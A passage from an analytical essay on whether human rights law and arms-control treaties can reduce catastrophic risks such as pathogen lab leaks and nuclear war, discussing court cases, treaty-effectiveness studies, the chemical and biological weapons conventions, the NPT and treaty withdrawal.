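The ban would rarely apply, because nearly every research project has some prospect of a benefit. Many of the hardest cases would fall under the fourth principle, which is the weakest part of the proposal. People who agree on the right to life can still disagree about how much risk to accept for a vaccine, and a vote in the laboratory's home state would not make the decision legitimate for people in neighboring countries.

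### What the Human Rights Committee added

When Vöneky gave her lecture, the Human Rights Committee was still drafting General Comment 36, its interpretation of the right to life. She relied on a 2015 draft that gave states a "due diligence obligation" to take long-term measures against general conditions that might eventually threaten life, such as industrial accidents. The final text, from October 2018, is softer, saying only that states "should" take appropriate measures. But it adds that they should prepare plans for disasters, including radioactive accidents and massive cyberattacks.

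Another passage in the final text helps her more. According to the Committee, the duty to protect life extends to reasonably foreseeable threats, and a state can violate it even if nobody dies. If this is right, the people near the influenza laboratory would not have to wait for a leak to complain.

The Committee also said that the threat or use of weapons of mass destruction is incompatible with respect for the right to life and may be an international crime. It said that states must not develop, produce, test, acquire or stockpile such weapons, and must destroy the ones they have and protect against accidental use. This goes well beyond the ICJ's 1996 opinion, in which the judges said that the law of armed conflict determines whether a killing in war violates the right to life, and could not decide whether using nuclear weapons in extreme self-defence would be lawful. But the Committee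 added that states must do all this "in accordance with their international obligations". A nuclear power can read this to mean that it must destroy its arsenal only if another treaty already requires it to.

General comments are not binding. The ICJ said in 2010 that it should give great weight to the Committee's interpretations but did not have to follow them. Governments have disagreed with this comment on points that matter for catastrophic risk. In 2017 the United States told the Committee that it did not accept that Article 6 obliges states to protect people from interference by private parties. People living near a private laboratory would need that protection. Individuals can complain to the Committee only about states that have joined a separate protocol. Of the nine nuclear-armed states, only France and Russia have done so.

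### How likely, and how soon?

The usual test for whether a state has failed to protect someone's life comes from *Osman v United Kingdom*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in 1998. In 1988, a London teacher who had become obsessed with a pupil shot the boy and killed his father, and the family argued that the police had ignored warnings. The Court said that a state breaches its duty if the authorities knew, or ought to have known, of a "real and immediate risk" to the life of an identified person and failed to take reasonable steps to avoid it. The judges set this high standard because the police cannot prevent every crime, and they found that the family had not met it.

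Few existential risks are immediate in this sense. The difficulty also arises with slower disasters. When New Zealand deported Ioane Teitiota to Kiribati, a country of low-lying Pacific islands, he argued that rising seas threatened his life there. In 2019 the Human Rights Committee found no violation, with two members dissenting. It accepted that Kiribati might become uninhabitable within 10 to 15 years, but said this left time for Kiribati and other countries to protect its people. It also said that general conditions in a country create enough risk to make deportation a violation only in the most extreme cases. But it added that life in a sinking country could become incompatible with the right to life with dignity before the country was underwater.

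Low probability creates a deeper problem than delay. Suppose that the influenza laboratory has a 1-in-a-million chance each year of causing a pandemic that kills a tenth of the world's 8 billion people:

- Risk to each person: 1/1,000,000 × 1/10 = 1 in 10 million a year
- Expected deaths worldwide: 8 billion × 1/10,000,000 = 800 a year

A judge who considered only the applicant would see a risk more than a thousand times smaller than the average person's yearly risk of dying on the road, while a regulator who considered everyone would see an average of 800 deaths a year. Vöneky argues that severity can make up for low probability. That argument works for the regulator but is harder to apply for the judge, because the harm to the applicant is no more severe if a billion other people die too.

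The best reply is that a state also has a general duty to regulate dangerous activities, which protects the public as a whole. In 1993, methane exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul and killed 39 people, two years after experts had warned the authorities of the risk. In *Öneryıldız v Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights said that protecting life requires rules for licensing, operating and supervising hazardous activities. The danger in that case was also immediate, but a licensing system is useful only if it exists before an emergency.

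In January 2025 the same court went further in a case about decades of illegal waste dumping near Naples. The residents did not have to prove that the waste had caused their illnesses, and scientific uncertainty about its exact effects did not excuse Italy's inaction. Still, the judges knew that the waste was there and was toxic. No international court has yet applied the right to life to a disaster that has never happened and may be impossible. These cases give fairly good support to a duty to assess such a risk, but much less to a duty to spend heavily on reducing it.

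### Victims nobody can name

Human rights law developed largely in response to cruelty against particular people, such as the torture of a prisoner. Nobody can say in advance who a pandemic's victims will be, but Vöneky argues that the purpose of the rule against killing justifies extending it to risks that could kill large numbers of people.

The law professor I. Glenn Cohen supports her on this point in a chapter on the right to health, which Voeneky and Neuman summarise. He considers three reasons for favouring identified people over statistical ones: their needs are more certain, people feel distress when they refuse help to someone they can see, and the law may require this preference. He starts from the equal worth of all human lives and does not think these reasons justify making the preference part of the right to health.

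Somebody still has to bring the case, and courts normally hear only people affected by a violation. The European Court faced this problem in *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz v Switzerland*, decided in April 2024. An association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women and four of its members complained that their government was exposing them to deadly heatwaves by doing too little about climate change.

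The Court set a very high threshold for individuals, who must show that climate change exposes them to especially intense harm and that they have a pressing need for individual protection. None of the four women met it. An association can sue more easily. It must be lawfully established in the country or otherwise entitled to act there, its purpose must include defending people's human rights against climate change, and it must be genuinely qualified to represent the people affected. It does not have to show that any of its members could have sued alone.

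The association won by 16 votes to 1 because Switzerland had missed its earlier targets and had not set a proper limit on its remaining emissions. But the judges based the ruling on the right to respect for private and family life, and did not decide whether the right to life applied. They also justified the special rule for associations by pointing to the particular features of climate change. In the Naples case, the court refused to extend that rule to associations complaining about toxic waste, so a group worried about the influenza laboratory probably could not rely on it either.

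There are reasons for this caution. Ramiro (2022) raised the idea on an online forum in *Would it make sense to use human rights law against catastrophic risks*. One participant replied that treating everything as a human rights issue would make it harder to focus on the most important ones. Another imagined British residents delaying a computer chip factory for years because planners had not considered the risk that AI would cause human extinction. Ramiro conceded that people might abuse such rights, but expected judges to act only on dangers they could understand, such as risky virus research. Voeneky and Neuman also warn that broadening rights too far could make them "blurred, unrecognizable, and inoperable".

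### People in other countries

A state's human rights duties mainly protect people on its territory or under its control. On the day of the Swiss judgment, the European Court rejected a case that six young people from Portugal had brought against their own country and 32 others. The Court held that people abroad do not come under a country's jurisdiction just because its emissions affect them. On this approach, the families across the border from the influenza laboratory could not sue the laboratory's home state.

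Other bodies recognize broader duties to people abroad. General Comment 36 extends the duty to people abroad whose right to life a state's activities affect directly and reasonably foreseeably. In 2017 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights said that a state can owe duties to people in other countries if it has effective control over the activity that harms them. A virus leak would fit these tests better than carbon emissions do, because investigators might be able to trace it to a single building.

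The territorial limit also matters less as the disaster gets bigger. A virus that could kill everyone would kill the home state's residents too, so the safeguards the government owes them would also protect the rest of the world.

But the government might still do too little. Suppose the laboratory's home state has 80 million people, or 1% of the world's population. If it counted only its own residents, it would weigh the cost of safeguards against 8 expected deaths a year instead of 800. A safeguard clearly worth its cost for the world as a whole might then look disproportionate. The territorial limits of human rights law also remain a serious obstacle when the danger falls mostly on foreigners, as it would if a country cooled its own climate and weakened the monsoon elsewhere.

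### People not yet born

Vöneky points out that in 157 countries a child born today can expect to live more than 70 years, and that this child already has rights. States should therefore consider risks over roughly the next 70 years, which is long enough to cover a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic in the coming decades. She doesn't claim that human rights protect future generations, so she avoids the question of whether people who do not yet exist can have rights.

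However, this approach leaves out much of what makes extinction different from other disasters. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everyone. If only living people count, the second war is about 1% worse, because it kills 80 million more people out of 8 billion. Parfit thought the difference was far greater, because the second war would also prevent all future human history.

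The Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations, which legal and human rights experts adopted in February 2023, argue that no human rights treaty limits rights to the present and that each generation holds the Earth in trust for the next. This argument is persuasive for dangers such as leaking nuclear waste. If someone buries a bomb that explodes in 200 years, the victims have a complaint even though none of them was alive when the person buried it.

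Extinction is a harder case because the principles define future generations as people who do not yet exist but will exist. If humanity dies out, there are no such people, so no future person's right to life has been violated, unless there is a right to be born. Cohen discusses a similar problem with people whose existence depends on a present decision, and says that treating them as rights-holders raises very complicated moral questions. The idea of a trust may work better here, because a generation could breach it by destroying what it was supposed to pass on.

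Governments have been more cautious than the experts. In September 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Declaration on Future Generations, which promises to safeguard their "needs and interests" but does not say that they have rights. In the Swiss case the European Court accepted that later generations would bear an increasing burden, but said that states' obligations under the European Convention on Human Rights cover people alive now. The ICJ's 2025 climate opinion treats fairness between generations as a guide to interpreting other rules. A state therefore has no clear duty to people of the distant future that those people, or anyone speaking for them, could enforce.

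| Text | Who adopted it | Whom it binds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966) | States | Its parties |
| General Comment 36 (2018) | Human Rights Committee | Nobody, though courts may give it great weight |
| Teitiota decision (2019) | Human Rights Committee | Not formally binding, even on New Zealand |
| Maastricht Principles (2023) | Experts | Nobody |
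| KlimaSeniorinnen judgment (2024) | European Court of Human Rights | Switzerland; the Court will probably follow it in climate cases against other members |
| Declaration on Future Generations (2024) | UN General Assembly | Nobody |

### A crime of endangering humanity

In *Endangering Humanity: An International Crime?* (2017), the political theorist Catriona McKinnon proposed prosecuting individuals, rather than states, for an offence called postericide. A person would commit it through intentional or reckless conduct that is systematic and fit to bring about the near extinction of humanity. The offence would protect present and future people.

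The proposed crime of postericide would punish people for creating a risk of extinction, just as national laws already punish drunk drivers who reach home without hitting anyone. Prosecutors could therefore act before an extinction, which no court would survive to punish. They also would not need to identify victims or decide whether unborn people have rights, because guilt would depend on what the accused did and knew.

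Recklessness normally means knowing about an unjustified risk and taking it anyway. A laboratory director who hid reports of failed air filters might be reckless, while one who relied on a careful but mistaken safety study would not. Even the first director might avoid conviction, because a single experiment may not count as systematic and a 1-in-a-million chance may not make it "fit" to cause near extinction. People must be able to know in advance what criminal law forbids, so lawmakers would need to settle how likely the disaster must be. The same difficulty arises with climate change, since no oil executive's decisions alone could bring humanity close to extinction. Prosecutors could argue that leaders of large organisations knowingly contributed to a common danger, but the link between one person's choices and the outcome would be weak.

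The threat of prison could also do harm if it led scientists to hide accidents. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by protecting people who report problems promptly.

McKinnon's proposal would also need governments' consent. The International Criminal Court is the obvious place to try the offence, but the United States, China, Russia and India are not members. Even members could refuse to accept a new crime, which would protect their nationals from prosecution for it. Leaders of nuclear-armed states would have a strong reason to refuse, because keeping a large arsenal ready for use is intentional, systematic and arguably fit to bring about near extinction. A national parliament could adopt the offence without waiting for other governments, and could apply it to the directors of a private laboratory, who cannot be defendants before the European Court of Human Rights or the ICJ.

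## Do binding treaties change what states do?

Someone living near an influenza laboratory would like a treaty with clear safety standards and inspectors, but the years of negotiation would be worthwhile only if the treaty changed how the laboratory's home state behaved. Researchers have tried to measure whether treaties change what states do, and the results of the largest attempt so far were discouraging.

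### What 224 studies found

Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, combined the quantitative research on treaties between more than two countries. Over ten years, they searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that estimated a treaty's effects. Only 82 reported enough detail to combine statistically. The final analysis used 199 estimates and covered 53 treaties. They had published their plan in advance, in *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, which made it harder to pick convenient comparisons afterwards.

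The studies measured outcomes ranging from trade flows to child labour, so the team made the results comparable by converting each one into a Z-statistic. This is normally the estimated effect divided by its standard error (the typical size of the estimate's statistical error). A large positive Z-statistic means that a benefit is unlikely to be due to chance.

Only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved what governments intended. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security had no measurable effect on average. *Does the WTO Promote Trade?*, a newer review that combines 2,547 estimates from 71 papers, also finds a positive average effect on trade, although the estimates vary widely and some are negative.

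Outside trade and finance, enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty's institutions, was the only design choice associated with better results. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, add that treaties negotiated in larger forums seemed to have smaller effects, perhaps because negotiators weaken a text to satisfy more governments. They conclude that, outside trade and finance, new treaties without enforcement are unlikely to be worth the effort and may do harm.

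This is a problem for the law on catastrophic risk, which relies heavily on reporting, assessment and consultation. But the evidence is weaker than the conclusion suggests. Poirier and Hoffman themselves say that many treaties either have not worked or have been "insufficiently studied". The difference matters to a government deciding whether to negotiate a new treaty, because a treaty that has been insufficiently studied may have worked.

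Z-statistics also mix up the size of an effect with the precision of the estimate. Suppose that one treaty reduces a harm by 2%, with a standard error of half a percentage point, while another reduces it by 20%, with a standard error of 12 points:

- First treaty: 2 / 0.5 = 4
- Second treaty: 20 / 12 = about 1.7

A treaty can look much more successful than another with ten times the estimated benefit if the larger estimate misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Trade economists have detailed figures for most countries over many decades, so they can detect small effects that research on weapons would miss.

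Human rights research has another measurement problem. The political scientist Christopher Fariss argued in 2014 that organisations such as Amnesty International look harder for abuses than they once did, and count more acts as abuse. A country's score can therefore stay the same while its conduct improves. When he corrected for this, he found that countries that had joined the UN Convention against Torture had better records, although earlier research had suggested the opposite. This is a reason for caution about one of the most surprising results in the 2022 synthesis, that the Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with worse human rights practices and more child labour.

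### States choose which treaties to join

Nearly all research on treaties faces a harder problem, because governments often join treaties they already intend to follow. Their later compliance therefore does not show that the treaty changed their behaviour.

Suppose that there are 100 countries and that 20 of them want a certain weapon. A treaty bans the weapon but has no effect on anyone. All 80 uninterested countries join it, along with 5 of the 20 that want the weapon and intend to cheat:

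- Members that build the weapon: 5 of 85, or about 6%
- Non-members that build the weapon: 15 of 15, or 100%

A simple comparison would make this useless treaty look like one of the most successful in history.

In 2005, political scientists disagreed about whether a commitment to the International Monetary Fund (IMF) changed what governments did. IMF members can accept a duty not to restrict payments for imports and other current transactions. Beth Simmons had found that governments that accepted the duty were less likely to impose restrictions. Jana von Stein replied that most of these governments had already given up restrictions, so the treaty had screened states rather than constrained them. In *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, Simmons and Hopkins (2005) answered that a treaty can do both. They matched governments that had accepted the duty with similar ones that had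 not, and still found an effect.

Matching is only as reliable as the researcher's information about what governments already wanted. Yonatan Lupu tried to infer this from the other treaties each state had joined, then compared members and non-members that seemed equally likely to join. According to a summary by PoliSciData, he found that the UN convention on discrimination against women improved women's rights, but he found no notable effect from the Convention against Torture or the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which contains the right to life that Vöneky relies on.

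Selection can also make a treaty look worse than it is. *Effects of the Convention on the Rights of the Child* points out that some governments join human rights treaties without intending to comply, because membership may help them enter an international organisation or deflect criticism. If abusive governments are especially keen to join for these reasons, members may have poor records even though the treaty has done some good.

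The same problem affects the findings on timing and enforcement. In an account published by Democracy Without Borders, Hoffman says the effects were much smaller when measured from ratification rather than signature, and absent when measured from a treaty's entry into force. He takes this as evidence that treaties work by socialising governments during the negotiations. But the same pattern could appear if governments sign just after changing their policies for other reasons. Governments may also accept sanctions mainly in treaties they expect to keep. If so, adding sanctions to other treaties would achieve less than the averages suggest.

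### Why weapons treaties are different

The average effect of treaties, even if measured perfectly, might be a poor guide to how well treaties against catastrophe work. Environmental treaties could do poorly on average and still include a success like the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which the International Science Council says is often considered the most effective environmental agreement.

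Statistical studies also need events to count. Suppose that without a certain treaty there would be a 1% chance of nuclear war each year, and that the treaty halves it. Over 50 years, the chance of having no war would be:

- Without the treaty: 0.99^50 = about 61%
- With the treaty: 0.995^50 = about 78%

The treaty would be very valuable, but the most likely outcome would be 50 years without a nuclear war whether or not states adopted it, so nobody could tell from that outcome whether the treaty had worked.

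Average compliance is also the wrong measure for some weapons. If 99% of governments obey a ban on engineered viruses but one secretly releases such a virus, the treaty has failed at its main purpose.

Oversight may matter more for weapons than for human rights, so the finding that it makes no difference may not apply to arms control. Governments lose little by ignoring another government's torture of its own citizens, but they have a strong reason to respond when a rival secretly builds missiles, and inspectors can give them time to do so. The best way to examine this is to look at individual treaties. The bans on chemical and biological weapons are useful to compare because they have similar aims but very different institutions.

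| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Biological Weapons Convention |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In force since | 1997 | 1975 |
| Staff in 2019 | About 500, with a yearly budget of about €70 million | Three |
| Reporting | Compulsory declarations of weapons, former weapons factories and many industrial chemicals | Yearly reports that members agreed to exchange, though many do not send them |
| Routine inspections | Yes | No |
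| Who handles a complaint | The convention's own bodies, which can decide by a two-thirds majority | The UN Security Council, where five states have a veto |
| Largest known breach | Syria's chemical attacks after it joined in 2013 | The Soviet weapons programme |
| How the breach came to light | Mostly through international investigations | Mostly through defectors |

### Chemical weapons: destroyed stockpiles and repeated attacks

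Eight members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declared stockpiles totalling more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watched the stockpiles being destroyed. Russia finished in 2017, and the United States destroyed its last declared munition in July 2023, eleven years after the final deadline. No other treaty has removed an entire declared class of weapons of mass destruction under international supervision.

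Some of this would have happened anyway. In 1985, before the treaty existed, the US Congress ordered the army to destroy most of the American stockpile. India is better evidence that the treaty mattered. In 1992, India and Pakistan promised in a joint declaration never to produce or acquire chemical weapons. Five years later, when the treaty required India to declare its stocks to inspectors, it disclosed about 1,000 tonnes, which it finished destroying in 2009.

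In Syria, inspections helped eliminate a declared chemical stockpile but did not prevent further chemical attacks. In August 2013 a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed hundreds of people. Under threat of American air strikes, Syria joined the convention and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to remove and destroy. But its air force later dropped chlorine on towns, and in April 2017 a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun killed more than 80 people. Investigators from the OPCW and the United Nations concluded that the Syrian government was responsible. In 2021 the convention's members suspended Syria's voting rights.

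Syria had lied in its declaration of its chemical weapons programme, and the inspectors had doubted it for years. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the OPCW said more than 100 sites might have been connected with the programme, far more than Assad had declared.

The convention also has a stronger tool, the challenge inspection. Any member can demand a short-notice visit to any site in another member's territory, and the other member has no right to refuse. No government has ever demanded one. A government may fear that inspectors will find nothing, or that its rival will demand a visit in return. After the poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in Salisbury in 2018, Britain asked the OPCW to identify the nerve agent but did not demand to inspect a Russian laboratory.

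### Biological weapons: a ban without inspectors

The Soviet Union was one of the three depositaries of the Biological Weapons Convention. Soon after signing the treaty in 1972, it created Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that secretly worked on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other agents. The whole Soviet programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people and was probably the largest biological weapons programme in history.

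In April 1979, anthrax spores leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The American government suspected the truth, but the convention gave it no right to send inspectors. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992. In 1994, the biologist Matthew Meselson and colleagues published a map showing that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

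The convention did not stop the Soviet programme or expose it for almost two decades. It may have made the programme safer for Soviet leaders by giving other governments a reason to relax. The United States kept to the ban, but President Richard Nixon had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, so its compliance is weak evidence that the treaty changed anything.

The inspection protocol that the Bush administration rejected in July 2001 would have required members to declare their most relevant facilities and accept visits to them. It would also have created an organisation to investigate suspected breaches. American officials objected that the protocol would not catch cheaters and would expose military and commercial secrets.

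Their first objection is partly right, because biology is much harder to inspect than chemistry. An army needs tonnes of nerve agent, and large stocks are difficult to hide. A small amount of bacteria can be grown into a large one within days, in equipment that also makes vaccines. Suppose that inspectors visit 1,000 suitable facilities, one of which makes weapons. They have a 50% chance of recognising it, and a 2% chance of wrongly suspecting each innocent one:

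- Expected correct alarms: 1 × 50% = 0.5
- Expected false alarms: 999 × 2% = about 20

Only about one alarm in 40 would be correct, so inspections would be a poor basis for accusations. They could still guide further investigation and make cheating harder. A programme the size of Biopreparat would have had dozens of sites to disguise and thousands of employees who might talk.

The working group that members of the Biological Weapons Convention set up in 2022 was supposed to finish before the next review conference, due by 2027. In December 2024 it failed to agree even on a first package of measures. In September 2025 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system, but he didn't explain how the system would work. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, published in April 2026,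 argues that the convention already provides a legal basis for screening orders of synthetic DNA, and that members would only need to clarify this. But it says consensus on new or expanded obligations would probably be difficult to reach in the present political climate.

The chemical and biological weapons bans each failed to stop a government determined to break them. But chemical weapons inspectors supervised the removal of most of Syria's declared arsenal, and later investigations identified the perpetrators of several attacks. Under the biological weapons ban, other governments had to wait for a defector to reveal the violation.

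### Has the Non-Proliferation Treaty worked?

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has been in force since 1970. The five states that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons.

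In 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Only ten countries have built them, and South Africa has since dismantled its bombs. Pugwash (2026), an organisation of scientists concerned with nuclear weapons, credits the Non-Proliferation Treaty with significantly constraining their spread. But Kennedy's warning was a guess, and many countries might have decided even without the treaty that the bomb was not worth building.

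The best quantitative evidence comes from *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), in which Matthew Fuhrmann and Lupu applied Lupu's method of comparing states with similar treaty commitments. They found that states that had ratified the NPT were considerably less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This is encouraging because the NPT is a security treaty that relies on inspections and has no automatic sanctions, and the 2022 synthesis suggests that treaties of this kind would have little effect.

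This evidence does not settle the question, however, because only about 30 states have ever seriously considered nuclear weapons, and a few doubtful cases can change the result. A government's other treaties may also be a poor guide to its secret military plans.

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman offered a rival explanation in 2015. They argued that the Non-Proliferation Treaty worked because the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons and pressured their own allies. South Korea, for example, ratified the treaty in 1975 while Washington was pressing it to give up its weapons programme. If Coe and Vaynman are right, the treaty still helped, because inspections showed the superpowers where to apply pressure. But it would work less well when powerful states no longer shared the aim of stopping proliferation.

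Membership of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not stop Iraq, Libya and North Korea from running secret nuclear weapons programmes. War and later inspections ended Iraq's programme. Libya gave up its programme in a deal with Britain and the United States, and North Korea built nuclear weapons.

The treaty's disarmament promise has a weaker record. World stockpiles have fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to 12,241 in January 2025, according to figures in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). But most reductions followed the end of the Cold War and separate agreements between Washington and Moscow. Several nuclear powers are now expanding their arsenals.

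Members meet every five years or so to review the treaty. In May 2026 diplomats from 130 states spent four weeks in New York without agreeing on a final document. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the main obstacle was a sentence saying that Iran may never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Diplomats said the United States insisted on keeping criticism of Iran in the text. Iran rejected this and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities, which were under IAEA safeguards.

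The president of the 2026 NPT Review Conference, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, never put the draft final document to a decision. By then, Geo News reported, the draft no longer directly called on the United States and Russia to negotiate new limits on their arsenals, and it no longer mentioned North Korea's nuclear programme. States last agreed on a final document in 2010, according to Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026). The United States blocked agreement in 2015 over a proposed conference on a Middle Eastern zone free of weapons of mass destruction, and Russia blocked it in 2022 over a Ukrainian nuclear power plant it had occupied.

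Do called a third failure "disastrous" for the regime. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, argues more narrowly that because all three conferences deadlocked over one regional dispute, review conferences should not focus on such disputes, though they cannot ignore them. Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, reported that the divisions remained in late November 2026.

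The treaty does not depend on these documents. If a conference fails, members still have the same duties and the IAEA still has the legal right to inspect. The greater danger is that a government that already doubts the bargain will see less reason to stay in the treaty.

### Leaving a treaty

States can usually leave a weapons treaty lawfully and at short notice.

| Treaty | Notice required to withdraw | What has happened |
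| --- | --- | --- |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Three months | North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | Six months | The United States left in 2019 |
| New START | Three months | Expired in February 2026 |
| Landmine ban | Six months, but a state at war remains bound until the war ends | Five European states left in 2025 and 2026 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Three months | Nobody has left |
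| Chemical Weapons Convention | 90 days | Nobody has left |

North Korea gave notice in 1993 that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but suspended the notice one day before it took effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving immediately, arguing that it had already served all but one day of the notice period. The other members never agreed on whether this withdrawal was valid. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006. Leaving a treaty does not excuse earlier breaches, but by then that rule made little difference. A government can develop nuclear expertise as a member, with help from other members, and leave when it is ready to build a bomb.

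The INF Treaty of 1987 shows that a treaty can achieve a lot even if it does not last. It banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991 and inspected each other's sites. From 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a forbidden missile, and in 2019 the United States left the treaty. The Munich Security Conference's *Nuclear Order* describes the treaty's end as part of a longer decline in arms control that began when the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002.

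New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and allowed up to 18 on-site inspections a year. It could be extended only once, by up to five years, and the two governments did this in 2021. Inspections stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty expired in February 2026 with no successor, so the two countries that own about 90% of the world's nuclear warheads no longer have a treaty limit on how many they deploy.

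The 1997 landmine ban may be the most worrying example, because the states leaving it had complied with it. Finland joined in 2012 and destroyed about a million mines. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland decided to leave because they might need mines to defend their borders with Russia or its ally Belarus. Russia had never joined the ban. Ukraine could not leave because it was already at war. In 2025 it declared that it was suspending the treaty instead, and several other members objected.

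For years the treaty had changed what these governments did, and they left it lawfully. But a ban that lasts only until a government feels seriously threatened is a poor safeguard against catastrophic weapons, since a government would be most tempted to use them when under such a threat.

If treaties prohibited withdrawal, many governments would refuse to join. A longer notice period might be more acceptable, and it would give other states more time to negotiate and inspectors more time to see what the departing government was doing. Some duties survive withdrawal. A state that left the Chemical Weapons Convention could lawfully rebuild a stockpile after the 90-day notice period, but customary law would still forbid it to use chemical weapons in war.

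### When no court or council can act

A government can also stay in a treaty and ignore it if nobody can hold it to account. The Marshall Islands had good reason to test whether a government could be held to account, because the United States exploded 67 nuclear devices there between 1946 and 1958, and some islanders have never been able to go home.

In 2014 the Marshall Islands sued Britain, India and Pakistan at the International Court of Justice. It accused Britain of breaking the duty to negotiate disarmament under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and India and Pakistan, which never joined the treaty, of breaking the same duty under customary law. The court dismissed the cases because it found no evidence that the three governments knew or must have known that the Marshall Islands opposed their positions. The Marshall Islands had criticised the nuclear powers at a conference in Mexico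 shortly before it sued, but the majority of judges thought its statement was too general to create a dispute with any one of them.

The votes were 9 to 7 in the cases against India and Pakistan. The dissenting judges reasonably argued that the lawsuits themselves had made the disagreement obvious, and that the Marshall Islands could in principle write to the three states about it and sue again. But in 2017 Britain changed the terms on which it accepts the Court's jurisdiction. It now excludes disputes about nuclear weapons unless the other four nuclear powers in the NPT also accept jurisdiction and take part in the case, which makes a second case against Britain practically impossible.

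The UN Security Council has much more power than the Court. It can authorise force or impose sanctions that bind every UN member. But either decision needs nine votes from the Council's 15 members, and any of the five permanent members can veto it. The Council will therefore not act against any of those five, which are also the states that the NPT recognises as nuclear powers, and it often cannot act against their allies.

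In February 2017 Russia and China vetoed UN Security Council sanctions on Syria for using chemical weapons. Later that year, Russia vetoed the renewal of the joint UN and OPCW investigation that had blamed Syria for the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun. The Council had imposed sanctions on North Korea after its nuclear tests, but in March 2024 Russia used its veto to end the work of the experts who monitored those sanctions.

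The Biological Weapons Convention is especially vulnerable to this problem because its members must take formal complaints to the UN Security Council. Russia made the first such complaint in 2022, alleging that Ukraine and the United States were running biological weapons laboratories. Russia produced no convincing evidence, and only China joined it in voting for an investigation. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. The result was probably right, but those three countries could also have blocked a well-founded complaint against any of them.

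Governments have found partial ways around the veto. Since 2022 the General Assembly has held a debate after each veto, which makes the vetoing state explain itself but does not reverse its decision. The members of the Chemical Weapons Convention found a more effective way in June 2018, after Russia had ended the joint investigation. They voted 82 to 24 to let the OPCW itself identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Russia voted against this but could not block it, because it has no veto under the Convention.

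A treaty on pathogen laboratories could give inspectors and a majority of its members the power to investigate from the start. They could establish what had happened and suspend a violator's rights, but only the Security Council could require every country to impose sanctions. A state with such a laboratory could avoid all of this by not joining, and stronger inspection powers would give it more reason to stay out.

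## Can a few binding principles make up for incomplete coverage?

The influenza laboratory's neighbour could propose a short treaty that binds its members to a few principles, such as taking care, sharing information and meeting every year, and leaves the safety standards for later. Governments would find this easier to accept than strong inspection powers, and nearly all of them might join. But joining would not in itself make the laboratory safer, so the case for such a treaty depends on what its members do next.

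### Why strict treaties tend to be small

Political scientists measure a treaty's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. States can have an excellent record of complying with a treaty that has no depth. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, agreed that states generally comply with their treaties, but warned that this is often because governments write treaties that require little of them. A deep treaty is harder to sustain because each member has more to gain by cheating, so it needs stronger penalties.

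The economist Scott Barrett explained why deep treaties also struggle to attract members. In *Self-enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), he assumed that nobody can force a state to join a treaty or stay in it. An invented example with ten states shows the logic. Suppose that a safeguard costs the state that adopts it 5 units and gives every state, including that one, a benefit of 2:

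- All ten adopt it: each gains 10 × 2 − 5 = 15
- One adopts it alone: it gains 2 − 5 = −3
- Three adopt it together: each gains 3 × 2 − 5 = 1, while each outsider gains 6

Each of the three members has a reason to stay, because if it left, the other two would lose by continuing and would stop. A fourth state would not join, since it would give up 5 for an extra benefit of 2. The treaty therefore stays at three members, although all ten states would be far better off if everyone joined.

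If each safeguard instead benefits every state by only 0.55, nine members would not cover their costs, so the treaty works only if all ten join, and then each gains just 0.5. In models like this one, every state joins a treaty only when there is little to gain from it. Real governments are less calculating, and many treaties have well over a hundred members. But the model shows that a deep treaty needs some way to make states worse off if they stay outside.

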